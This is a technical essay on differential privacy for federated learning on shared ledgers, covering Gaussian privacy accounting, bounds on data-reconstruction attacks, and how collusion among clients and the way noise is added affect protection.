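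On MNIST, their private models reached 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε of 0.5, 2 and 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

### Every noisy gradient counts as public

Abadi and colleagues decided against adding noise only to the finished model because nobody has a useful, tight description of how a neural network's final parameters depend on one example, and noise for the worst case would ruin the model. They protected every training step instead. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle explain in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) that the analysis treats all the noisy gradients as released, and the guarantee extends to the final model through post-processing.

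When a company trains on its own servers and publishes only the final model, this accounting may be too pessimistic. Hayes and colleagues cite proofs that, in some simple settings, the final model has a stronger guarantee than the full series of gradients. That stronger guarantee doesn't apply on a shared ledger, because everyone sees the full series. In earlier research, attacks by an observer of all the gradients came close to the limit set by the accounting, so it is about right for anyone who sees them all.

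The ledger therefore adds nothing to ε if it records only what the accounting assumes, one noisy sum per round. If it shows each client's update separately, the guarantee for that client depends on the noise in that update alone. The small ε in the moments accountant's example also depends on random sampling, and the reduction in ε from sampling assumes that nobody learns which examples were used in each step.

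### Privacy loss as a test

A more exact way to count the loss starts from an attacker who sees the output and must decide whether Alice's data was in the dataset. The attacker can make two mistakes, a false alarm (saying that Alice's data was there when it was not) and a miss. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes a procedure by its trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of misses for each rate of false alarms. The paper builds on work by Wasserman and Zhou (2010).

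For Gaussian noise, the curve depends only on μ, defined above. An attacker does exactly as well as someone who sees one draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and must guess whether its mean is 0 or μ. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They regard μ = 3, where an attacker can keep both error rates at 7%, as essentially no privacy.

μ also has a simple composition rule, with nothing lost in the calculation. Rounds with μ₁, μ₂ and so on combine to

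μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

The reason is easiest to see when a client sends the same update each time. After 100 rounds, the attacker has 100 readings, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations if the client took part. Averaging them makes the noise ten times smaller and leaves the shift alone, so the shift is now one full standard deviation. Dong and colleagues prove that an attacker can't do better than this when the updates vary and depend on earlier rounds. With a clipping bound C, noise σ on the sum and T rounds, the rule becomes

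μ = C · √T / σ

For the 100 clients, μ = 1 × √100 / 10 = 1, so the exact condition gives ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The same noise also satisfies (3.1, 0.001), (2, 0.021) and infinitely many other pairs. Each pair is true but incomplete. If the attacker tolerates false alarms in 1% of cases, a single (ε, δ) pair limits the chance of detecting a client who took part to e^ε × 1% + δ. That limit is about 80% for the pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) and 9.5% for (2, 0.021). The full curve gives 9.2%.

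The table shows how the privacy loss grows with the number of rounds when the noise stays the same. The last column gives the highest possible detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Rounds | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 400 | 2 | 10.0 | 37% |

Running four times as many rounds doubles μ, and holding μ at 1 for 400 rounds would take noise of 20 instead of 10.

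An ε of 10 therefore sounds worse than it is, at least when it comes from Gaussian noise. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that deep-learning practitioners often accept any ε below 10, and that standard conversions then allow an attacker to infer a hidden attribute with more than 99% accuracy. With μ = 2, an attacker choosing between two equally likely neighbouring datasets is right at most 84% of the time. That is still weak protection for a yes-or-no secret. Reconstructing a whole record is usually harder, and the limit on the attacker's success depends on how many possibilities they start with.

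μ is exact only when every unit takes part in every round. Random sampling changes the shape of the curve, and *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) points to a limit theorem by Dong and colleagues for such cases. It shows that the combined curve of many steps, each with a small loss, approaches that of Gaussian noise with some μ. Nothing comparable exists for (ε, δ) pairs. No single pair describes the combined loss of several steps exactly, and finding even the smallest ε for a given δ is computationally hard in general, which is why accountants work with other quantities and convert at the end.

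The figure of 4.4 assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one client. If a client instead swaps its data for different data, its update can reverse direction, and the sum can move by up to 2. The same noise then gives μ = 2 and ε of about 10. If the clients are hospitals, a patient with records at two of them has weaker protection, because removing that patient changes the data of both. Each update can move by up to 2 and the sum by up to 4, so the limit for this patient is μ = 4, even though every hospital followed the protocol correctly. This agrees with a general result by Dong and colleagues that a group of k units has k times the μ of one.

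## Does the guarantee limit reconstruction, and by how much?

Epsilon, delta and μ limit how well an attacker can tell whether a client took part in training. When hospitals train together, though, their participation is often public, and the secret is what their records contain. The same guarantee also limits how well an attacker can reconstruct those records. In the example of 100 clients, where μ is 1, an attacker who starts with 10,000 equally likely candidates for a secret has a 0.01% chance of guessing it. Reading the noisy sums from all 100 rounds can raise that chance to at most 0.33%. For an attacker who starts with ten equally likely candidates, the chance can rise from 10% to at most 39%.

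### An attacker who knows everything else

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied the informed adversary, who knows every training record except one, the trained model, the training algorithm and its settings, and possibly something about the missing record. For linear and logistic regression without noise, they derived a formula that recovers the missing record exactly from the finished model. For neural networks, they trained thousands of models, each with a different stand-in for the missing record, and then trained another network to reconstruct the record from a model's parameters. This recovered recognisable images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. When they trained the classifiers with differential privacy, the attack failed even at large ε. At small ε it returned realistic digits that looked nothing like the true ones.

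Few real attackers know every other record. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives its worst-case adversary the sum of all clipped gradients except the target's, and describes this knowledge as not realistically available. But on a shared ledger, 99 of 100 clients have it if they collude. They can recompute their own clipped updates and subtract them from the noisy sum, which leaves only the last client's update and the noise.

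Subtracting the other records' gradients can decide whether an attack works. Hayes and colleagues ran an attack on noisy gradients with and without this step. When the training set contained four other records, the attack did somewhat worse without subtraction. With 128 others, it did no better than random guessing.

A coalition of all clients but one therefore nearly matches the informed adversary. It is slightly weaker if the privacy unit is a single record, because it doesn't know the last client's other records. If the clients add the noise themselves, the coalition knows its own share of the noise, which makes it stronger. The limits below assume that no attacker knows any of the noise. They also apply to every weaker attacker, including an outside reader, as long as the designer measures the attacker's starting knowledge correctly.

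### Success compared with guessing

An imperfect reconstruction can still do harm. Balle and colleagues give the example of an attacker who recovers the licence plate of a car in a photograph but gets the background wrong. Their definition therefore lets the designer choose an error measure ℓ and a threshold η, and a reconstruction succeeds if its error is below η. The definition also uses a prior, a probability distribution describing what the attacker believes about the target before seeing any output.

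Let S be the records the attacker knows and Z the target, drawn from the prior. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every S and every attack R,

Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(S ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ

The probability covers both the draw of Z and the noise in M. Robustness means little without a comparison, because an attacker with a short list of candidates will often guess right anyway. Balle and colleagues compare γ with the baseline success κ, the best chance that a single fixed guess z₀ has without any output:

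κ = the maximum over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η]

If the plate has four digits and the attacker considers all 10,000 combinations equally likely, κ is 1/10,000. When some values are more common than others, κ is the probability of the most likely value. If 1% of people use the same password, κ for an exact guess is at least 1%, no matter how many passwords are possible.

### From the guarantee to a limit

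The derivation is shortest for pure differential privacy, where δ = 0. For each possible secret z, let A(z) be the set of outputs from which the attack would correctly reconstruct z. The definition of differential privacy compares a run that includes z with a run that leaves the target out:

Pr[M(S ∪ {z}) is in A(z)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S) is in A(z)]

Now average both sides over the prior. The left side becomes the attack's success rate. On the right, the output comes from a run in which the target played no part, so the attacker's guess cannot depend on the secret and succeeds at most as often as the best fixed guess. That gives

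success ≤ κ · e^ε

With ε = 1, an attacker with 10,000 candidates succeeds at most 0.027% of the time. With two candidates the formula gives 136%, which is no limit at all. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, avoid this by replacing κ · e^ε with

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ)

The bound multiplies the attacker's odds by e^ε, rather than the probability, so the resulting probability never exceeds 100%. At ε = 1, even odds become e to 1, a probability of about 73%. Here, ε compares two datasets that differ in the value of one record, which is stricter than comparing datasets with and without that record.

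Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, so its trade-off curve replaces the factor e^ε. Let f(α) be the miss rate on that curve at a false alarm rate of α. Any reconstruction attack can be used to test whether a candidate z was in the data, where the test returns "yes" if the reconstruction counts as correct for z. If this test has a false alarm rate of a(z), its detection rate is at most 1 − f(a(z)).

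The attack's success rate is the average of these detection rates over the prior, and the average of a(z) is at most κ, for the same reason as before. The function 1 − f rises more and more slowly, so the average of its values can't exceed its value at the average. Therefore

success ≤ 1 − f(κ)

Kulynych and colleagues proved this for both conventions about neighbouring datasets. They also showed that the same formula covers an attacker who infers a single attribute, or who singles out one person from a list. The formula for Gaussian noise had already appeared in work by Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*:

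success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, μ moves that position to the right, and Φ turns it back into a probability. An attacker can't get around the limit by concentrating on some candidates. If the attacker in the running example ignores half of the 10,000 candidates and names each of the others twice as often, the limit is 0.55% for the candidates it names and zero for the rest, an average of 0.28%.

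### The limit for 100 clients

For κ = 1/10,000, Φ⁻¹(κ) is −3.72. Adding μ = 1 gives −2.72, so the limit is Φ(−2.72), or 0.33%. If the attacker may submit ten guesses, κ rises to 0.1% and the limit to 1.8%.

Less exact descriptions of the same noise give weaker limits. Kaissis and colleagues showed that an (ε, δ) pair limits success to κ · e^ε + δ. For the pair with δ = 10⁻⁵, where ε is 4.38 before rounding, this comes to 0.80%. Balle and colleagues derived another limit from concentrated differential privacy, which bounds averages of powers of the probability ratio, much as the moments accountant does. Its parameter ρ equals μ²/2 for Gaussian noise, and as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ),

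success ≤ e^−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²

With ρ = 0.5 the bound is 0.44%. The Gaussian formula is never looser than either of the other bounds, because it uses the whole curve. An (ε, δ) pair can match it for one particular κ. For κ = 0.0001, the noise also satisfies ε = 3.22 with δ = 0.00077, which gives 25 × 0.0001 + 0.00077, or 0.33% again, though a designer who requires a tiny δ would never consider that pair.

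An attack can come close to 0.33%. Suppose that in every round, each of the 10,000 candidates would produce an update of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The best attack then measures how strongly the published sums point in each candidate's direction and picks the candidate with the highest value. It succeeds about 0.30% of the time. With two candidates whose updates point in opposite directions, the best attack succeeds 84% of the time, exactly the formula's value at κ = 1/2. Kulynych and colleagues conjectured that such cases of equality exist.

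The derivation compares each run with one that leaves the client out, so a designer can use the μ of 1. Using the μ of 2, for a client that swaps its data, gives a valid but much looser limit of 4.3%. Swanberg and colleagues report much tighter limits than Kulynych and colleagues for unequal candidates, but they start from the swapping convention. In the running example, the attack that reaches 0.30% leaves almost no room for a tighter limit.

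The table gives the Gaussian limit for other numbers of equally likely candidates and rounds, with the noise unchanged.

| Candidates | 25 rounds (μ = 0.5) | 100 rounds (μ = 1) | 400 rounds (μ = 2) | 1,600 rounds (μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.33% | 4.3% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 22% | 39% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

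After 1,600 rounds the limit is nearly empty for anyone with a hundred candidates or fewer.

### How close real attacks come

Hayes and colleagues tested reconstruction attacks on DP-SGD in a setting close to that of a coalition reading a ledger. The attacker saw every noisy gradient and knew every training image except one. For MNIST, they trained a network with 7,960 parameters on 1,000 digits. For CIFAR-10, they used 500 images and retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both runs took 100 steps, used every image in each step, and had a δ of 10⁻⁵.

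Their first attack had no list of candidates. It subtracted the known gradients from each of the 100 training steps and ran a million steps of gradient matching on what remained. In tests on 1,000 target images, it began to work between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An attack that used only the finished model had errors orders of magnitude larger at high ε, so publishing every round helps the attacker in practice as well as in theory.

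A second attack started from a list of ten images that included the target. For each candidate, it computed the clipped gradient at every step, took its inner product with the noisy gradient that remained after subtraction, and summed the results. The true image tends to have the largest total. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 10 and 100, the attack's success rate came very close to the limit that Hayes and colleagues computed by simulating the noise. The older limit, based on averages of powers, was 100% at ε = 10 and 100. On MNIST, longer lists lowered both the limit and the attack's success rate. The two stayed fairly close for up to about 1,000 candidates when ε was below 10, but the gap widened at larger ε.

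The two attacks show how much a list of candidates helps an attacker. When Hayes and colleagues scored both attacks against the same lists, the success rates differed by about a factor of ten. The first attack began to work only at high ε values, but this therefore doesn't show that an ε of 100 is safe against an attacker with a short list.

One experiment showed that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. On MNIST with ten candidates, Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵, then varied the sampling rate, the probability that a step uses a given record, adjusting the noise to keep the same guarantee. At a sampling rate of 1%, the limit on success was about 0.20 and the best attack reached 0.15. At 99%, the limit was 0.35 and the attack reached 0.32. Kaissis and colleagues explain that these runs share one (ε, δ) pair but have different trade-off curves, which give different values at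 κ = 1/10. A designer who wants to limit reconstruction should compute the limit from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of rounds. The lower risk at 1% also depends on the attacker not knowing which steps used the target.

In another MNIST run, some gradients were shorter than the clipping bound of 1, with an average length of 0.9 at ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = 40. The attack fell further below the limit there than in a run where clipping shortened every gradient. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the lower success is real, since noise hides a short gradient more easily. If every candidate in the running example produced updates of length 0.5, μ would effectively be 0.5 and the limit would fall to 0.06%. But a designer can't count on this, because the lengths depend on private data.

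### Long records and short secrets

These experiments fit a general pattern in which large privacy budgets still protect long, unpredictable records but not short secrets. A reconstruction can't contain more information about the target than the published sums do. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) bases its own limit for DP-SGD on this fact. For Gaussian noise, the information in all rounds together is at most μ²/2 nats. For the 100 clients, that is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, about any one client, compared with 13.3 bits in a four-digit number.

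Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, used the same reasoning to find how large a budget can be before a record of d numbers becomes recoverable. They proved a lower limit on the average squared error of any attack, as a share of the error from guessing all zeros. If the d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, their limit simplifies to

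relative error ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

For a record with 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, no attack can reduce the error by more than 0.03% when ρ = 0.5. When ρ reaches 3,072, no attack can reduce the error below 14% of its original value.

They then showed, for linear regression with noise added to the finished parameters, that an informed adversary can succeed once ρ is much larger than d. At the true solution, the gradients of all the records and the regularisation term (a penalty on large parameters) sum to zero. The attacker computes the part that comes from the known records and the penalty, and the missing part points along the unknown record. The noise makes this direction approximate, but it becomes accurate when ρ far exceeds d. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images showed the same transition.

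The threshold depends on the dimension of the attacker's uncertainty. If the records lie in a space of s dimensions and the attacker knows that space, the threshold falls from d to s. Photographs have strong regularities, so their effective dimension may be far below the number of pixels. For the four-digit plate, the formula based on ρ no longer limits reconstruction once ρ reaches ln(10,000), or about 9.2, which takes about 1,840 rounds in the running example. At that point, the same noise could still protect the random-looking detail in a photograph but leave the plate number exposed.

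### Choosing the baseline

All of these limits depend on κ, which a designer has to estimate from what attackers might know. Kulynych and colleagues also give a limit that holds for every κ, so it needs no estimate. The gain over the baseline is at most the largest gap between 1 − f(κ) and κ, which for Gaussian noise is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. For the 100 clients, this is 38 percentage points, and an attacker could gain that much only from a baseline of about 31%.

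They applied this to the 2020 US Census, which published its state-level statistics with an ε of 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The standard conversion from ε gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on an attacker's gain over the baseline. The method of Balle and colleagues lowers this limit to 73 points, and the full trade-off curve lowers it to 52. The published statistics and their noise are the same in all three cases. A gain of 52 points would still be serious, for instance if it raised an attacker's success from 24% to 76%.

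Kulynych and colleagues also report a gain of less than 0.001 points for an attacker who infers a disease that affects one person in 10,000. That can't be the general limit for an attacker with a baseline of one in 10,000, because a Gaussian curve with a largest gain of 52 points has a μ of about 1.4, and the formula then allows a success rate of about 1%, a hundred times the baseline. The small figure makes sense for an attacker who guesses that everybody is healthy, because that guess is already right 99.99% of the time and leaves almost no accuracy to gain. But accuracy is a poor measure of harm when the secret is who has the disease.

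An organisation could also make its system look safer by assuming an ignorant attacker, and Kulynych and colleagues warn against this. A shared ledger makes κ harder to choose because the noisy sums stay available, and the relevant κ is the one at the time of the attack, which may come years after training. If a leak elsewhere cuts an attacker's list from 10,000 candidates to ten, the limit rises from 0.33% to 39%, although nobody has published anything new about the training run. Of that 39%, 10 points come from the leak, and the ledger can add up to 29.

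### What the limit leaves out

The baseline κ has to include everything the other clients' data reveal about the target. An outside reader may start with less knowledge than a coalition of those clients and learn general facts from the ledger. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain profile have the same diagnosis code, and a reader can learn this from the trained model. A reader who began with 10,000 equally likely codes can now guess such a patient's code correctly 30% of the time, although the table's limit for that starting point is 0.33%. The guarantee still holds, as it did for Alice and the smoking study, because a coalition of the other hospitals could have worked out the 30% from its own records. κ was therefore 30% from the start, and the correct limit is 68%.

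Hayes and colleagues also point out that an attacker may reconstruct a record that was never in the training data if the training data contain very similar records.

Related records cause a similar problem. Swanberg and colleagues require the targets' data to be independent, because otherwise one person's information can influence the output through several records. If a hospital in the coalition also holds a patient's record, κ for that record is 1, so there is nothing left to protect. If the coalition holds a close relative's record, κ for an inherited condition may be far higher than the condition's frequency in the population suggests.

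The limits are also averages over the attacker's prior and the noise. An attacker who always guesses the most common password succeeds every time against a client who uses it, however much noise is added. Balle and colleagues note that pure differential privacy can limit reconstruction for every output, but weaker versions, such as the one Gaussian noise satisfies, cannot. Under the weaker versions, some rare outputs point strongly to the true record, and the formula only ensures that they contribute little to the average.

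### From robustness back to differential privacy

Since large budgets can protect long records, a designer might hope to drop differential privacy and require only reconstruction robustness. Balle and colleagues proved that strong enough robustness implies differential privacy anyway. Take any two possible records, z and z′, and an attacker who gives z a probability of 1/(e^ε + 1) and z′ the rest. Suppose that, for every such pair, no attack identifies the true record with probability above γ. Then the training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

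δ = (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε

or with δ = 0 if this is negative. The proof needs only one simple attack. Choose any set E of outputs, and guess z if the output falls in E and z′ otherwise. This attack succeeds with probability

(Pr[M(S ∪ {z}) is in E] + e^ε · (1 − Pr[M(S ∪ {z′}) is in E])) / (e^ε + 1)

By assumption this is at most γ. Multiplying by e^ε + 1 and rearranging gives the inequality that defines differential privacy.

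For ε = 1, the attacker starts out 73.1% sure that the record is z′, and can be right that often by always naming it. A defence that does not satisfy the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0035 leaves at least one pair of records on which some attack is right more than 73.2% of the time. Pruning and rounding, which use no randomness, are extreme cases. A designer who accepts a large ε to add less noise is therefore relying on every attacker having many candidate records left to choose from.

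## Who adds the noise, and what can colluding participants remove?

The limits on reconstruction assume that the attacker knows none of the noise. Without a trusted server, the clients usually draw the noise themselves, and colluding clients can subtract the noise they drew. Two systems that publish equally noisy sums can therefore protect a client very differently.

### Central, local and distributed noise

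With central noise, clients send their clipped updates to an aggregator they all trust, which adds noise to the sum. With local noise, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, so it doesn't need to trust anyone. With distributed noise, each client adds a share that is too small to protect its update alone. A cryptographic protocol then reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the shares add up to the full amount of noise.

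A central guarantee covers only the noisy sum, not individual updates that are also on the ledger. Suppose a system like BlockFL, which stores every device's raw update, also adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the sum before changing the model. After 100 rounds, the noisy sums alone would have μ = 1, as in the running example. But anyone who reads the ledger can attack the raw updates instead, for which no finite ε holds. The ε for the sums would be correct but would not protect anyone, because differential privacy has to count everything the attacker sees as output.

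### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) builds on a version that Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each pair of clients uses a key exchange to agree on a random number that stays secret even if others can read their messages. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

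Suppose three clients hold the updates 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 35, clients 1 and 3 share 80, and clients 2 and 3 share 51. The clients publish

client 1: 4 + 35 + 80 = 119, which wraps to 19
client 2: 7 − 35 + 51 = 23
client 3: 2 − 80 − 51 = −129, which wraps to 71

The published numbers add up to 113, which wraps to 13, the true sum. Each one looks random to anyone who lacks at least one of the secrets behind it. The clients could therefore post these numbers to a ledger, where any reader could add them up.

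Suppose three clients send updates of 4, 7 and 2, and only the sum, 13, is revealed. If clients 2 and 3 collude, they can subtract 7 and 2 from 13 and learn that client 1 sent 4. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because they need only the sum and their own updates. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) states the formal guarantee that a coalition learns nothing beyond the sum and what its members already know. Most protocols guarantee this only for coalitions of up to half the clients.

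Zhang and colleagues asked when the other clients' updates would hide a client's data from an attacker outside the coalition well enough to satisfy differential privacy without added noise. They give an example with four clients where this fails. The last quarter of the entries is zero in the first three clients' updates, so if the fourth client changes one record, those entries of the sum change with nothing to hide the difference. The others' updates therefore have to vary at random in every direction in which the client's own update can change. If this variation is Gaussian, ε is finite, and its size depends on the direction with the least variation. They conclude that these conditions almost never hold in practice, especially for deep networks, which often have too many parameters for the data to make the updates vary in every direction. Secure aggregation therefore still needs added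 noise.

### The same noise under six arrangements

When independent noise terms add up, their variances add, so 100 shares with a standard deviation of 1 give a sum with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. An outside reader can't tell this sum from one to which a trusted aggregator added noise of 10. But if m clients collude, they can subtract their own m shares. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of √(100 − m), and after 100 rounds

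μ = 10 / √(100 − m)

The table applies this to the running example. The noise figures are standard deviations, and the last column gives the limit for an attacker with 10,000 equally likely candidates.

| Who adds the noise, and what others see | Noise protecting one client | μ after 100 rounds | Limit on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted aggregator adds 10 and publishes the sum | 10 | 1 | 0.33% |
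| Each client adds 1, and only the sum is visible | 10 | 1 | 0.33% |
| Each client adds 1, only the sum is visible, and 50 clients collude | 7.1 | 1.41 | 1.1% |
| Each client adds 1, only the sum is visible, and 99 clients collude | 1 | 10 | no useful limit |
| Each client adds 1, and the ledger shows every update | 1 | 10 | no useful limit |
| Each client adds 10, and the ledger shows every update | 10 | 1 | 0.33% |

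Distributed noise withstands moderate collusion fairly well, but its protection drops quickly as more clients collude. The limit is 4.3% when 75 clients collude, 29% when 90 do and 77% when 95 do. A client that secretly adds no noise weakens the guarantee as much as one that reveals its share of the noise, so clients also need some proof that the others added theirs.

When the ledger shows every update, an outside reader can learn as much about a client's update as 99 colluding clients can. The reader sees each update with noise of 1, which corresponds to ε of about 92 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This applies to a noisy-update design like PPBFL if its clients choose their noise to protect the sum but publish their updates individually.

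A designer who expects collusion can make each client's share of the noise larger. To keep μ at 1 against m colluding clients, each client has to add noise of 10 / √(100 − m). To allow for 50 colluding clients, each client adds 1.41, which raises the noise on the sum from 10 to 14. Allowing for 90 raises the noise on the sum to 32. Allowing for 99 raises it to 100, and each client then adds 10, the same as with local noise. The designer has to decide how many colluding clients to allow for, and anyone who can register many names on an open ledger can exceed that number.

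Local noise gives μ = 1 whatever the other clients do, but it puts ten times as much noise on the sum. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a squared error n times larger than with central noise when n clients average their values, or 100 times larger here.

Even at μ = 10, long, unpredictable records keep some protection. If a record could take more than about 10²³ equally likely values, an attacker's chance of reconstructing it is below 50%.

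### When the party that adds the noise joins the coalition

Central noise protects clients only if the aggregator keeps its noise secret. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens if it doesn't in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*. Their system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each client holds one share of the decryption key, and decryption takes all the shares. The model stays encrypted throughout training. When the clients want to inspect it, the server adds noise to an encrypted copy, which the clients then decrypt. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't accumulate in the model.

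Yıldırım and colleagues compared this with local noise of variance σ² on each update. With local noise, a coalition of all clients but one can isolate the remaining client's noisy update. If the updates are encrypted and the server is honest, the noise covering that client's update has variance K_s · σ², where K_s is the number of clients that train in each round. K_s was 5 in their experiments, so the coalition faced five times the variance.

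If the server joins the coalition, it subtracts its noise from the decrypted copy, and the coalition recovers the last client's update without noise. If that round's clients add the noise instead, a target that sat out the round is still exposed, because the coalition knows all the noise and can remove it from a model that the target helped to train earlier. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore have every client in the training group add an encrypted share, including those that sit out the round. The coalition then can't remove the target's share, but with K clients in the group the variance of that share on the same scale is only K_s · σ² / K. For K = 100, that is a hundredth of the variance under an honest server and a twentieth of the variance that local noise gives each update.

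Yıldırım and colleagues' measurements assume an honest server. In their experiment, 100 clients trained a classifier for handwritten characters for 500 rounds, and the researchers estimated ε from the success of simulated attacks. When the clients decrypted only the final model, the estimate was 6.0 with a test loss of 0.86, compared with 9.1 and 1.00 for local noise. When the clients inspected every round, the estimate was 8.4. These estimates are not guarantees, because a stronger attack could raise them. Yıldırım and colleagues consider collusion by the server unlikely because large, regulated institutions usually run such servers. On an open ledger, any participant might do the server's work, so it is safer to assume the weaker protection that remains if the server colludes.

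### Noise that its contributors cannot recognise

Byrd and colleagues try to prevent subtraction by hiding each noise term from the client that adds it. Before training, every client draws two noise terms for each of the others, masks them so that the receiver can't read them, and sends them through the server, which shuffles each pair. The receiver flips a coin and adds one of the two to its update, and the sender doesn't know which. The masks cancel in the sum, leaving ordinary Laplace noise.

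In simulations on census income data, 99 of 100 clients pooled their information to estimate the weights that the last client had learned. When clients drew their own noise, the estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the true weights. When the noise was hidden from the clients, the estimates from the best of four attacks accounted for 16%.

This is a large improvement, but it was measured only against the attacks that Byrd and colleagues tried. The coalition knows both values in every pair it sent to the last client, so all it's missing for those terms is the results of the coin flips. A formal guarantee would have to show how much those flips hide. Byrd and colleagues also write that the coalition faces n − 1, or 99, times as much noise as before. But the standard deviation of a sum of independent terms grows with the square root of their number, so the sum of 99 terms would have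 about ten times the standard deviation of one.

The experiment also shows that a small stated ε can give a client little protection against a coalition. Byrd and colleagues set ε to 0.0005, far below any value in the running example, yet the coalition recovered most of the variation in the weights when clients drew their own noise. That ε describes the effect of one record on the averaged model, whereas the coalition was estimating weights that the last client had learned from 200 records, after removing the other clients' contributions.

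The protocol assumes that no client drops out, which suits hospitals and banks better than phones. It also depends on the server to shuffle the pairs. Byrd and colleagues say that the server would need a secure shuffling protocol to withstand an extreme attack in which nearly all the clients are fake, but they did not implement one.

### Noise that cancels between pairs

A ledger can publish every update and still come close to the privacy guarantee of centrally added noise. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DECOR. Each pair of connected users exchanges a secret seed. In each round, both use the seed to generate the same Gaussian noise, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each user also adds a small amount of independent noise. The shared noise hides the individual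 updates but cancels in the sum, leaving only the independent noise.

Suppose 100 clients publish their updates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and each client also shares noise of standard deviation 10 with each of the other 99. By the formula of Allouah and colleagues, μ against an outside reader is then about 1.005 after 100 rounds, compared with 10 for independent noise alone. The shared noise cancels in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of only 10, so this protects clients almost as well as secure aggregation while their noisy updates stay visible on the ledger.

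Colluding clients know the seeds they share with the target and can subtract that noise. If 50 clients collude, the target still shares noise with 49 honest clients, and μ is 1.42. If 99 collude, only the target's independent noise remains, and μ is 10. Pairwise noise therefore solves the problem of published updates but not collusion. Allouah and colleagues equate full collusion with local differential privacy. In a sparse network, a single curious user can remove all the pairwise noise if it is the target's only neighbour.

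If one of the 100 clients drops out after the others have added their shared noise, 99 terms fail to cancel, and the noise on the sum rises from 10 to about 100, the same as with local noise. Allouah and colleagues tested DECOR with 16 users against an outside eavesdropper. Its accuracy on MNIST stayed within one percentage point of central noise, while local noise was almost ten points worse at the strictest setting.

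### Peer-to-peer networks

Users can also limit what others see by sending updates only to their neighbours in a network. In Muffliato, each user adds local noise to its value once, then repeatedly averages the result with its neighbours' values. By the time a value reaches a distant user, it has mixed with many other values and their noise. In a network of n users, the others' average privacy loss to a user who exchanges T messages is T/n times the loss under local noise, measured on a scale proportional to μ². With 100 users and four messages, this ratio is 4%, although a direct neighbour may still learn as much as it would under local noise.

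The gain disappears when the attacker sees every message, which Cyffers and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of their approach. On a ledger, any single reader sees every message. In some random networks without a ledger, a coalition of roughly log n users does too, if every other user has a coalition member as a neighbour.

Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay (2024), in *Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks*, study a variant in which one copy of the model travels from user to user and each user sees it only when it arrives. Their stronger guarantees depend on this limited view and on users not colluding. If every user posted the model to a ledger before passing it on, only their local noise would again protect them.

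Researchers disagree about whether peer-to-peer learning protects users better than a central server, even when nobody adds noise. Pasquini and colleagues found that peer-to-peer learning can expose users more. With a server, an ordinary user sees only the average of everyone's updates, while a peer receives its neighbours' updates one by one. Early in training, each update depends heavily on the sender's own data. Adding connections reduces that dependence but lets an attacker see more updates. An attacker who is connected to all the victim's neighbours can work out the model the victim started from, subtract it from what the victim sends, and invert the resulting gradient. Pasquini and colleagues used this attack to reconstruct images from batches of 16.

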